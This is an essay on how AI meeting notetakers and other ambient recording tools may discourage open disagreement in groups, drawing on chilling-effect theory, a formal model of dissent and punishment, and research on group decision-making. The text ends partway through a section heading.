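# How AI Systems That Record Communities Affect Dissent and Deliberation

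## Ambient AI logging and the disagreement it might suppress

In ambient AI logging, an AI system captures what a group says or writes, continuously or by default, and transcribes, summarises, stores or searches it, usually to help the group. The most familiar form is the AI notetaker, which records a meeting, transcribes it and writes a summary. Local councils use similar software for notes and transcripts, and doctors use versions called ambient scribes to draft clinical notes. Other systems read a workplace's chat messages and documents, or condense thousands of public comments into a few pages.

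These tools save time and keep track of commitments better than most people do, but people may disagree less openly when such a system keeps the record. Dissent means open disagreement with a group's majority, its leader or an authority. A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or action because they expect someone to observe, record or punish it. If AI logging chills dissent, a board or team may make worse decisions because someone withheld an objection, and outsiders affected by those decisions have less reason to trust them.

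### One objection and where it travels

In an invented case, seven people at a payments company meet on a Thursday to decide whether to release a new fraud filter before a holiday weekend. The manager wants to release it. The engineer on call says, "I don't think we can undo this if it fails, and I think we're rushing it to make the quarter." One colleague agrees aloud, and another agrees but says nothing. The manager listens, then decides to go ahead with the release. An AI notetaker runs throughout the meeting, and the manager's boss accepted the invitation but never joined.

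The meeting was a deliberation if people exchanged reasons before the decision and might have changed their minds. It also left unresolved disagreement, meaning disagreement that persists and stays visible after discussion or decision. How visible it stays depends on what happens to the engineer's remark now.

The first stage is capture, which the engineer may not know about. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) reports that Zoom and Google Meet notify users of a recording. However, some meeting software gives no clear sign of a notetaker, and a colleague's personal recording device may give none at all. Google tells administrators that anyone present in a Google Meet call can start the AI notes if the organiser's settings allow it. Slackbot, an assistant in Salesforce's workplace chat program Slack, captures audio from the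 user's own computer, so no extra attendee appears on the call. The journalist David Barry points out in *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* that clients and contractors may then get no notice. At this stage only the people in the meeting have heard the remark, though the audio may already be on a supplier's servers.

Software then transcribes the sound and labels each speaker by name, often by computing a voiceprint, a biometric profile of the voice. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that a scribe's draft note is not a direct record of a conversation, because each conversion changes the material. The colleague's silence leaves no words to transcribe. Crosstalk may also garble what people did say. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, users of scribes reported errors most often in consultations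 with several speakers.

Next a language model condenses the transcript. Google's *New ways to customize AI-generated meeting notes* (2026) describes a "Decisions" section that gives each outcome a status: Aligned, Needs further discussion, Disagreed or Shelved. If the status were Disagreed, later readers would see at least the outline of the engineer's objection. But users can switch the section off, and none of the labels quite fits a decision that a manager made despite an objection.

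Storage settings largely determine who can see a meeting's recording. According to Microsoft's *Teams meeting recording and transcript storage and permissions in OneDrive and SharePoint*, a Teams recording goes by default to the organiser's online drive, even if the organiser missed the meeting, and invitees from inside the organisation automatically get a link. In meetings of more than 250 people, some participants do not get one. The absent boss can therefore replay the remark about making the quarter, but an outside contractor who had raised the same objection could not, unless the organiser chose to share the file. Organisers can restrict access further, but only with a Copilot or Teams Premium licence.

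Retention periods vary greatly. Barry reports that Slack keeps data from paid accounts indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. Microsoft Teams can write an AI recap without saving a recording or transcript, and Microsoft keeps that recap for 120 days by default. Saving only the recap gives a hostile reader less to use against the engineer, but it leaves the engineer with no recording or transcript to show that the recap is wrong.

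Suppose the release fails, and a year later somebody asks the company's AI assistant who knew about the risk. Microsoft (2026) is developing "meeting memory" files that will let Teams users ask its assistant, Copilot, such questions about old meetings, even if the transcript has expired or nobody saved one. The feature is due for general release in January 2027. A search might vindicate this engineer, but a manager with access could also ask which staff object most often. The answer would be an inference about a person that no single meeting contains. Pragati Awasthi of Drexel University, whom Barry interviewed, describes a searchable database of how employees speak, hesitate, disagree and comply. Barry's article collects practitioners' opinions and gives no example of an employer that has run such a query.

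The remark can also leave the company. Blanche (2026), in *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?*, writes that most notetakers train their models on users' data unless the user changes the setting. Lawyers may also ask for the files. Microsoft's *Empowering employees after the call* includes a question for Microsoft's own data managers about what stored meetings mean for eDiscovery, the search of electronic records for legal proceedings.

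### What AI adds to tapes and minutes

Groups have kept records for centuries, and people who missed a meeting could always read the minutes, but minutes include only a small part of what people say. A tape preserves everything, but listening to it takes as long as the meeting did. A team that meets for five hours a week produces about 250 hours of talk in a year, which would take more than six working weeks to hear. Speakers could count on hardly anyone doing that. A language model can go through transcripts of the same meetings in minutes for very little money.

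Ambient AI logging can also combine several sources. The gentic.news article *Coinbase CEO Reveals Internal 'Oracle' AI Agent* reports that the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has described an internal AI agent that reads all the company's Slack messages, documents and sales records. The site infers much of the technical detail, so the article is better evidence of what companies want than of what the system does.

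A tape recorder ran only if someone decided to switch it on, but AI meeting notes are becoming the default. In January Google (2026) gave Meet users a setting, off by default, that starts notes automatically in every meeting they host. In July Google (2026) announced a setting for administrators that starts notes automatically in meetings of three or more people. It is on by default for two of the company's business plans and off for its enterprise and education customers. It takes effect no earlier than 21 September 2026, and individual users can override it. The threshold excludes private conversations between two colleagues but includes meetings large enough for a majority to form. In June Google (2026) also opened the feature to subscribers with personal accounts, and mentioned neighbourhood meetings as a use.

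Readers who missed the meeting matter more when the notes are, or seem, good enough to replace attendance. Fortune's *Gen Zers are using AI to skip meetings, get promoted faster* (2025) reports a commercial survey in which 41% of the workers who skipped meetings and relied on AI notes said they had missed important context. People in the room may change what they say to suit these readers. Alex Dukhovny, an executive at a communications firm, told Barry that workers learn to drop keywords into conversation so that the summary will include them.

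### How common the practice is

The best figures on adoption come from medicine. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation in 2025, based on a national survey of 2,203 hospitals. A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its doctors have the software, so the share of recorded consultations is probably lower. In Britain, 14% of the 1,003 survey respondents in *Ambient AI in primary care* used an AI scribe in August 2025, and another 39% intended to start soon.

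The figures for ordinary workplaces are weaker. In a July 2026 survey of 500 employed Americans, 33.4% had had an AI notetaker in their work meetings, and another 22.4% could not say whether anyone had recorded them, according to KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings*. A law firm commissioned the survey and wrote the article, which warns companies about their legal exposure. The polling company Gallup has no such stake, but it asked a narrower question. The blog mr-branding (2025) reproduces a table of Gallup's 2025 results, in which 12% of employees who used AI at work used meeting assistants or transcription tools. The table's other figures match those in the text of Gallup's own *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp). Since 45% of employees used AI at work at the time, that 12% is roughly one employee in twenty.

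Gallup's figure of one in twenty is compatible with the law firm's one in three because Gallup counted people who run the tool, while the law firm counted people who have sat in a meeting with one. A single user can expose a dozen colleagues. The figures are also a year apart, and AI use grew in that time. By August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

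There is no comparable percentage for public bodies. LPIP Hub's *AI in Local Government* found strong emerging use of note-taking and transcription tools in 101 published British case studies, but councils seldom publish case studies of tools they rejected. Central government is now building its own transcription tool, which MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes as software that records conversations between council staff and residents and drafts the case notes.

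### Two ways dissent can disappear

If the boss reads the notes from the Thursday meeting on Monday and finds no objection, there are two possible explanations. The engineer may have noticed the notetaker and either kept quiet or said only "I have a few small concerns". Or the engineer may have spoken as bluntly as before, and the summary left the objection out.

Self-censorship is withholding or softening what one thinks, for any reason. It harms everyone, starting with the colleagues in the room, who never get to consider the point. It was common long before AI, as people hold back out of politeness, loyalty or fear. It is a chilling effect of logging only if people would have spoken more freely without the logging. They must also know or suspect that they are being recorded, so a hidden device cannot silence anyone in the meeting it records, though people who discover it may say less in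 the next meeting.

When a summary leaves out an objection, the people in the meeting have still heard it, and only later readers miss it. Barry's interviewees give the example of a summary that records a team as aligned on next steps and omits the person who disagreed but chose not to fight. Researchers have found similar losses in other material. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time on public questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes this "opinion smoothing" as a known fault of such systems. Different prompts can reduce it. When *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) had models summarise conflicting historical accounts, ordinary prompts produced a consensus that did not exist, while a prompt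 to preserve conflict kept more of the disagreement.

Better summaries might reduce dissent. A summary that accurately reports "the engineer said the team was rushing to make the quarter" informs readers who weren't there, but it also gives the engineer a reason to be careful next time. A bland summary would protect the engineer but misinform the boss. Reporting the objection without the name would inform the boss and give the engineer some protection, although in a team of seven most readers could guess who raised it.

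The two losses are also easy to confuse in research. A researcher who finds few objections in AI summaries cannot tell whether people stopped objecting or the software left their objections out, unless there is a separate record of what people said.

### What would count as evidence

Studies of recording measure very different things, and it helps to rank these by importance. The less important ones are easier to measure.

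| Outcome | In the engineer's case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reported comfort | The engineer tells a survey that the notetaker is unpleasant | Uncomfortable people may speak anyway |
| Stated willingness to speak | The engineer predicts whether the objection would come out | People may misjudge what they will do in front of a manager |
| Actual speech | An observer counts the objections and notes how blunt they are | A lost objection matters less if everyone already knew the point |
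| The group's decision | The team releases the filter, delays it or adds a safeguard | A different decision may be better or worse |

Whether people accept being recorded does not show how recording affects what they say. *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automated minutes in automotive engineering, asked 41 people whether they would agree to recording if the software deleted the file afterwards and nobody used it for anything else. Most said yes, but many commercial products do not promise those conditions. In response to another question, four replies gave the inhibition of open discussion as a reason against recording. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer, offered more direct evidence about speech when he told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that he refuses to discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off. However, he is one person, in a profession with unusual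 duties of secrecy.

A study's design determines how well it can establish cause. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which teams get the notetaker. With enough teams, both groups should have a similar mix of bold and timid people, so if they differ in how much they object by more than chance would produce, the notetaker must be the cause. These experiments are usually less realistic than studies of real workplaces, because strangers who argue for an hour over an invented problem don't have a boss to fear or a career to protect.

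A natural experiment uses an outside event that changed conditions for some people or periods but not others. Google's July change could serve as one because it made automatic notes the default on some plans and not on others. A researcher could compare how meetings changed after September in the two groups of companies. The comparison would be valid only if meetings in both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if enterprise customers are larger firms with stricter legal departments. People in natural experiments face real stakes, but the method's main weakness is nearly always a rival explanation of this kind.

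Surveys can show how common an experience or opinion is if the sample resembles the population, but they are poor at showing cause. For example, if workers with notetakers report less candour, the reason may be that cautious companies are more likely to buy notetakers. Even answers to simple factual questions can change with the wording. In May 2025, 44% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had implemented AI. In August, after Gallup added a "don't know" option, 37% said their organisation had done so and 23% chose the new option.

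All three designs have difficulty capturing what people actually say, since a researcher comparing recorded meetings with unrecorded ones needs some record of the unrecorded ones. Observers can take notes by hand, but people may be wary of observers too. Participants can report afterwards what they held back, but these self-reports are weaker evidence. Occasionally a transcript becomes available that the speakers never expected anyone outside the room to read.

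## Theories of why people speak differently on the record

Lawyers, psychologists and communication researchers have different theories of why people hold back when someone may be watching. Most of these theories predate AI notetakers, and several concern governments rather than employers. Nearly all predict that recording can reduce dissent, but they differ on the cause, and therefore on which changes to a recording system would restore dissent.

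### Fear of punishment

In the standard legal account, people stay silent because they calculate that speaking is too risky. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, the US Supreme Court reasoned that critics of officials would hold back even true statements if they faced huge damages and might be unable to prove their case. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned this reasoning into a general theory. Even people who know that a remark is lawful have to consider that a court may get it wrong, and a rational person may decide that the remark is not worth the risk. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, notes that Schauer called the theory a "branch of decision theory". Schauer was thinking of fines, prison, civil liability and lost government benefits, but the same calculation applies in a meeting, where the punishment is more likely to be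 a poor appraisal or a missed promotion.

Suppose the engineer in the Thursday meeting gains 2 units from objecting but loses 20 if a hostile reader finds the remark. At a 2% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.4, so the engineer speaks. At 15%, the expected loss is 3, so the engineer stays silent. The break-even chance is the gain divided by the loss, or 10%. Now suppose the record also earns the engineer credit, perhaps because the boss later learns who foresaw the failure, and the gain doubles to 4. The break-even chance rises to 20%, so the engineer speaks even at a 15% chance of discovery.

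AI search mainly raises the chance of discovery, because it makes old remarks so easy to find. Keeping transcripts longer also adds to the risk. If the chance of discovery is 2% a year, it reaches 9.6% over five years and 11.4% over six, so keeping transcripts for a sixth year would silence the engineer even though nobody searches any harder. This assumes the remark would do as much damage in year six as in year one, which is doubtful if the boss has left by then.

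Search can also increase the gain, because it makes a correct warning easier to find. Summaries can raise or lower every term. If a summary omits the objection, the chance of discovery falls, but the speaker gets no credit for it. If a summary keeps the complaint about making the quarter but drops the technical reason for it, the remark looks like an attack on the manager, which increases the loss.

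The engineer acts on an estimate of the chance, which may be far from the true one because few employees know who can open a transcript or how long the company keeps it. The engineer does not weigh the team's interest in hearing the objection. Economists' career-concerns models, which researchers have applied to committees, add a subtler risk, looking incompetent.

A record may also reduce people's fear of other speakers. Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), whose abstract appears on LexBlog, points out that people speak less when they are afraid of another speaker. Norton is writing about physical safety, but a junior employee might similarly object more readily if a recorder restrained a bullying manager.

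Penney doubts that people make such calculations. In the criminal law research that Penney reviews, people seldom know the rules and often do not weigh risks against benefits, and one review found the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". This criticism applies more to fear of the law than to fear of an employer, because employees who have never read a libel law may still know what happened to the last colleague who objected.

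### A formal model of dissent and punishment

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, extend the calculation to a whole population and let the authority respond. The authority can be a government, a company or a social media platform. Each person has a level of desired dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and chooses a level of expressed dissent, a, which cannot exceed δ. The person's utility is

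U = β(1 − δ + a) − π

where π is any punishment the person receives and β is boldness, meaning how much the person cares about acting as they wish compared with avoiding punishment. The bracket equals 1 when people express everything they want to, and shrinks as they hold more back.

The authority chooses a tolerance, τ, and punishes only dissent stronger than τ. It also chooses the severity of punishment, ψ, and the level of surveillance, ν, from 0 to 1. It notices an act of dissent of strength a with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, so strong dissent is easier to notice even without surveillance. People know or estimate these settings and weigh the risk of punishment against their wish to speak.

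In the formula for noticing dissent, raising surveillance from 0.1 to 0.8 increases the chance of noticing a very strong objection (0.9) only from 91% to 98%. For a mild objection (0.3), the chance rises from 37% to 86%. If AI logging works this way, it adds the most risk for people who make the small complaints that used to pass unnoticed.

Under what Daymude and colleagues call uniform punishment, the authority punishes all dissent above its tolerance equally. Suppose the engineer has a desired dissent of 0.6 and a boldness of 2, and the authority tolerates dissent up to 0.2, about the level of "I have a few small concerns", and punishes anything above that with a severity of 1. With surveillance at 0.1, the blunt objection has an expected utility of 1.36 and the mild one 1.2, so the engineer is blunt. With surveillance at 0.8, the blunt objection falls to 1.08 while the mild one stays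 at 1.2, so the engineer mentions only small concerns. An equally bold colleague with a desired dissent of 0.7 would still speak out, because that colleague would have to hold back more dissent to stay within the tolerance.

Punishment that grows with the offence reverses this pattern. People with moderate objections voice them in full, since small offences are harder to notice and punished less severely. People with stronger objections tone them down, often to a level still above the tolerance. At a severity of 4, the engineer would express dissent of about 0.32 instead of 0.6 with surveillance at 0.1, and only 0.2 with surveillance at 0.5. A researcher who only counted objections would miss this change, because the count is the same in all these cases.

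The authority in the model dislikes both dissent and having to punish it. It can always eliminate dissent by tolerating none, observing everything and threatening a severe enough penalty. Under uniform punishment, any penalty above 1.2 (the engineer's desired dissent multiplied by boldness) would silence the engineer. Since everyone then obeys, the authority never has to carry out the threat. If a company has never punished an objector, its disciplinary records therefore can't establish whether its managers are tolerant or its staff are frightened.

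Real authorities do not know everyone's boldness in advance, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated one that learns by trial and error. It starts with a random moderate policy, changes one setting slightly in each round, and keeps the change unless its total costs rise. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority began with low tolerance but too little surveillance and severity to enforce it, and everyone dissented freely. Punishing them all would have raised its total costs too much, so over about 250 rounds it became more tolerant until it allowed everything. Then it gradually lowered its tolerance while increasing surveillance and severity. People with strong views reduced their dissent a little at a time to stay within the limit, and by the time the limit was low, defying it had become too risky for nearly all of them. Only the boldest still did, and they were few enough for the authority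 to punish. By round 5,000 it had suppressed almost all dissent.

The outcome depended heavily on the population's boldness. When average boldness was high and desired dissent was moderate, the authority almost never reached suppression within 10,000 rounds and instead tolerated nearly everything. Daymude and colleagues conclude that early resistance matters most, because large-scale punishment becomes feasible only after most people have complied. They give the example of Recall, a Windows feature that saves images of a user's screen. A public backlash delayed it, although Microsoft later brought it back in a modified form.

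Applied to a workplace, the model is close to a worst case. Its authority wants no dissent and learns nothing from it, while many managers want to know if a release is going to fail. In the model, a recorded objection can bring punishment but never credit. Daymude and colleagues take a round to be days to weeks, so 5,000 rounds would last more than 13 years even at one round a day, longer than most managers stay in a job. They compare the results with historical episodes, including Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, but do not estimate boldness or surveillance from data, so the model shows what fear of punishment could lead to but not how common that fear is.

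### Conformity, isolation and exposure

Penney's own theory replaces punishment, the cause of chilling in Schauer's theory, with social norms. When people feel watched or unsure of the rules, they do what they think others would do or expect of them, because going along with the group has usually been safer than acting alone. Penney's *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (2025), the introduction to a book on the theory, lists the conditions that strengthen this tendency: observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and the power and authority behind those threats. Each condition adds to the others. A transcript that names speakers, is open to their boss, and is covered by vague rules should therefore chill dissent more than a transcript with only one of those features.

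People can also conform without realizing it, as *The Conforming Effect* (Kaminski and Witnov, 2015) concludes from studies in social psychology. They may sincerely say in a survey that the notetaker made no difference, even though it changed what they said.

The theory also predicts that observation can make speech more extreme if extreme speech is the norm. A team that prides itself on harsh criticism should voice more of it when recorded. The theory is hard to refute after the fact, because a researcher could explain either more or less dissent by choosing a suitable norm. A fair test would need to measure the group's norm before recording began.

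In the 1970s the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a narrower social motive, the fear of isolation. In her theory of the spiral of silence, people constantly gauge which opinions are popular. Those who believe they are in the minority go quiet, which makes their view seem rarer than it is and silences more people. Three of the seven people in the Thursday meeting opposed the release, but only two said so. If the notetaker's presence had kept the second from agreeing aloud, the engineer would have seemed to be alone and might have dropped the matter next time. An AI summary that described the team as in agreement could have a similar effect on people who rely on it to learn what their colleagues think.

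People fear isolation in unrecorded meetings too, because those whose approval matters most to them are often in the room. A recorder can add to this fear by enlarging the audience and preserving unpopular remarks, but the theory gives less reason than Schauer's to expect a large change in how people speak.

The psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo (1975) considered two rival hypotheses about how people respond to surveillance. The first drew on deindividuation, which *Deindividuation* (Vilanova, Beria and colleagues, 2017) describes as a state in which people in groups stop seeing themselves as individuals and break norms more easily. Surveillance should do the opposite, making people feel individually exposed so that they avoid giving opinions. The second drew on research on reactance, the unpleasant state people feel when someone threatens a freedom. It predicted that people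 under surveillance would assert their opinions and attack whoever was threatening them.

To compare the two hypotheses, White and Zimbardo threatened some participants with having their opinions about marijuana videotaped and the tapes sent to the FBI. According to the abstract reproduced in Hacking With Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014), they varied this threat independently of whether the taping took place, which separates the expectation of surveillance from surveillance itself. They concluded that surveillance inhibits speech but also leads to "increased disrespect for the government and society itself". People may therefore comply while resenting the surveillance, so a team that has become quieter on the record is not necessarily more content.

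The experiment is weaker evidence that exposure was the cause, because participants discussing an illegal drug on a tape bound for the FBI also had good reason to fear punishment. *The Extended Chilling Effect of Facebook* (Marder, Joinson and colleagues, 2016) reports that psychologists have strongly questioned the deindividuation theory behind the experiment, although studies consistently find that people behave differently when they are identifiable and watched. *The Effect of Objective Self Awareness on Compliance in a Reactance Situation* (1978), an experiment that did not involve surveillance, found that people complied more when the researchers made them more self-conscious. If a recorder also makes people self-conscious, they are more likely to stay silent than to defy it. Speaker labels should then matter a great deal, because they attach each sentence to a person.

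### The internalised watcher and the dataveillance model

In the late eighteenth century Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison with cells around a central tower. Inmates cannot tell whether a guard is watching them, so they have to behave as if one always is. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as a model of modern power, arguing that people who are permanently visible come to supervise themselves. An AI notetaker creates a similar uncertainty, since speakers usually cannot see who later opens the transcript.

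So far this explanation adds little to fear of punishment as an explanation, which also depends on what people believe about the risk. The two differ over what happens when people learn that nobody is reading the record. Someone who was weighing the risk of punishment would speak freely at once, but someone who has internalised the sense of being watched would stay careful out of habit, perhaps even in meetings with no recorder.

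Büchi, Festic and Latzer (2022), in *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*, describe how such caution might develop. Dataveillance is the automated, continuous collection, storage and analysis of people's digital traces. Their model draws on the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, what they think others expect and whether they feel able to do it. In the model, when something makes people more aware of dataveillance, they think communicating online is more likely to have bad consequences, so they view it less favourably and intend to do less of it. People act on their beliefs about the data collection, even if those beliefs are inaccurate.

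The process starts with a trigger, a term used by Odermatt, Festic and colleagues (2025) in *Triggers of a Sense of Dataveillance*. In a workplace, a trigger might be a notice that recording has begun, or a colleague's old remark turning up in an appraisal. Daoust Braun and colleagues (2026) add people's reasons for communicating to the model, such as wanting to understand the news or feeling that friends expect a comment. Those reasons correspond to the gain in the engineer's calculation, and a strong enough one could outweigh the perceived risk.

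Büchi and colleagues also explain how short-lived reactions could add up. A data scandal causes a sharp drop in free communication, most of which soon recovers. If each recovery is slightly incomplete, the normal level falls over time. Suppose free communication starts at 100, and each scandal removes 15 points, of which 13 return. After five scandals the level is 90, though no single episode seems to have done lasting harm. The incomplete recovery is a hypothesis, and confirming it would take years of repeated measurements.

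As a first check on how common the problem is, Büchi and colleagues surveyed 1,202 internet users in Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. Some 45% agreed that they did not always share their opinions online because the resulting data traces could harm them, and 20% said the same about looking up certain topics. Each statement gave a reason for the behaviour, so respondents had to judge their own motives, which people do unreliably. Festic, Büchi and colleagues have since tested the model in an experiment.

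In a recorded meeting, unlike in the settings the model describes, speaking itself creates the trace. Someone worried about online traces can decide not to post, but an employee who wants to leave no trace in a meeting must stay silent or raise the point elsewhere.

### Reasons to doubt that recording chills dissent

Courts and scholars have often doubted that surveillance silences people in any lasting way. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the plaintiffs argued that they could challenge a US surveillance programme because it had changed their behaviour. The US Supreme Court disagreed, calling such harms "self-inflicted injuries". The ruling was about who may sue, but it reflects a wider suspicion that people who say surveillance chills speech are relying on imagined fears.

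Some sceptics argue that people get used to being recorded. A notetaker that seems intrusive in the first week may go unnoticed by the tenth. Büchi and colleagues agree that the initial reaction fades quickly, and disagree only about whether it fades completely. Stable behaviour after several months can mean that people are comfortable again, or that they have resigned themselves to saying less. To tell which, researchers must compare how people speak now with how they spoke before the recorder arrived.

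Another doubt is that most people have nothing to hide and so don't mind being recorded. This is probably true of most remarks in most meetings. Four of the seven people on Thursday had no objection to suppress, so a study that averaged over the whole team could report a small effect even if the notetaker had silenced all three dissenters. People who don't mind being recorded in principle may also still hold back in practice. *Mass Surveillance Has a "Chilling Effect" on Online Expression* (Fisher, 2016) describes a study by Elizabeth Stoycheff in which people who believed they had nothing to hide held back minority opinions on social media the most. But Stoycheff studied government surveillance of Facebook, and someone who trusts the authorities on national security may feel differently about a manager.

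Some people may respond to recording with defiance, objecting more loudly out of reactance or because they want their objection on the record. Loud objections from a few people could then hide the silence of many in a simple count of objections. Researchers would need to track individual people, or at least compare mild objections with strong ones, to see both effects.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

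The accounts make different predictions about what happens when an organisation changes one feature of its recordings.

| Account | What should bring dissent back | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | A believable guarantee that nobody with power over the speaker can read the record | Assurances about who will read it that the speaker does not believe |
| Conformity | Evidence that the group expects people to object | Lighter penalties while the norm stays the same |
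| Exposure as an individual | Removing names and voices from the record | Shorter retention with the names still attached |
| Fear of isolation | A secret poll showing that others agree | Locking out readers who were not in the room |
| Internalised watcher | A long period without any recording | Proof that nobody opened the old recordings |

Many changes that organizations make in practice would fit several theories. Removing names from transcripts makes people less exposed but also harder to punish, so a recovery in dissent would not show which mattered. Keeping the names but denying managers access would be a better test, because people should speak up again if fear of punishment was the cause and stay cautious if exposure was. However, denying managers access also signals that the company wants people to object, which could change the norm. An experiment could separate the effects of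 access and norms by varying managers' access and the team's stated attitude to criticism independently.

What people say off the record also helps distinguish between the theories. If the engineer says nothing in the recorded meeting but complains to the same colleagues in the corridor afterwards, fear of isolation is an unlikely explanation, because complaining to them risks the same disapproval. If the engineer is just as quiet in the corridor, the record may not be the cause, or caution may already have become a habit. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how freely the team talked before it started using the notetaker.

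## Theories of what groups gain from open disagreement and from records

An engineer who keeps quiet to avoid trouble may be making a sensible choice, but the other six people in the room don't learn what the engineer knows. How much this matters depends on what open disagreement does for a group. Political theorists and psychologists have several theories about this, some of which also explain why groups should want a record.

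### Catching mistakes

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for open disagreement in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, in which case people who silence it lose the chance to correct themselves. It may be partly true and supply something the majority's view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the opposite. Mill thought the main obstacle to open disagreement was social disapproval rather than the law. Disapproval leaves unpopular opinions alive but "induces men to disguise them".

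On Thursday, the engineer's objection could help even if it was wrong. To answer it, the manager would have to explain how the team could undo the release, and might notice that nobody had a plan.

Psychologists have found a common situation in which discussion doesn't bring out the facts, contrary to what Mill expected. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, describe three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all the facts are equally important. Everyone knows all four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and each person also knows two facts for A that nobody else does. Each person therefore knows four facts for B and three for A, so all three prefer B, even though their combined knowledge favours A. Psychologists now call this a hidden profile.

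Stasser and Titus tested the idea by having groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, 83% of 18 groups chose the one with the most good qualities. When the researchers split that candidate's good qualities among the members, only 18% of 38 groups did. Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. In one version of the split, 25% of individuals preferred the best candidate before the discussion and 20% did afterwards.

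One cause is that a fact known to more members has more chances to be mentioned. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact known to one has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they gave two members information favouring one inferior candidate and two members information favouring the other. These groups did no better. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested this again in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), with 135 groups of three choosing among four job candidates.

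| Members' preferences before the discussion | Hidden-profile groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others, and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%. One group whose members agreed compared preferences and stopped without mentioning any facts. The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant, so the benefit of dissent when no member is right is less certain than the benefit of having a member who is right.

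If a notetaker led the one person with a different view to hide it, a group could lose much of this advantage. But the groups studied had no manager to fear, and the researchers gave them a task with a right answer, which many real decisions lack.

### How a dissenter changes other people's thinking

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that dissent is useful even when nobody adopts the dissenter's view. In *Minority Influence Theory*, she writes that people who hear dissent look for more information and consider more options, even if the dissenter is mistaken. Serge Moscovici, who pioneered research on minority influence, had made a narrower claim. According to Martin in *Minority influence and argument generation*, Moscovici thought that a minority prompts people to produce arguments for and against its position, while Nemeth thinks it leads them to a wider and more original range of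 arguments.

An experiment by Martin and Hewstone, in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, contradicted Nemeth's theory. They gave people a problem with a solution, then asked them to solve a similar one. The benefit of dissent may depend on the task and on whether the dissenter's idea is any good.

A group worried about silence could appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to object. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth considers this a poor substitute because a true believer stimulates other people's thinking in a way that a role-player cannot. Mill similarly wrote that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them. However, *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions in a hidden-profile task than groups that simply talked.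 They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Another advantage of the role in a recorded meeting is that an employee can later say the objection on the transcript was part of the job.

### Losing a decision and continuing to disagree

Voicing disagreement can also affect whether people accept a decision they opposed. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set work goals for students. Some students could give their opinion before the decision, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change the decision, thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

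Having argued against the release may therefore make the engineer more willing to accept it. But the result for students who spoke too late also means that a hearing can satisfy people without giving them any influence, and a manager could invite objections just to satisfy people. This is harder to do when objections stay on record, because others can later check whether anyone answered them.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that discussion should aim at agreement. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that some political conflicts have no rational solution, so any consensus reflects somebody's power and excludes somebody. In her agonist view, named from the Greek word for a contest, democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She warns that conflict may return in a more hostile form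 if institutions hide it behind an apparent consensus. An agonist would therefore object to meeting notes that describe a divided team as aligned, even if everyone had agreed to carry out the decision.

Theorists who favour deliberation reply that it does not require full agreement. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, propose a more modest goal they call meta-consensus. Under meta-consensus, people agree on which values and options deserve a hearing but still disagree about which to choose. The adversaries in Mouffe's theory also need some agreement of this kind, or they would have no reason to tolerate each other.

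Agonists and deliberative theorists still disagree about how much reasoned discussion can settle. In the Thursday meeting, discussion should help answer the factual question of whether the team can undo the release, but whether a good quarter is worth the risk to customers may divide people permanently. Both sides have grounds for keeping that second disagreement visible, agonists because they expect it to last and deliberative theorists because a later majority may want to reopen it.

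### How one person's silence can spread

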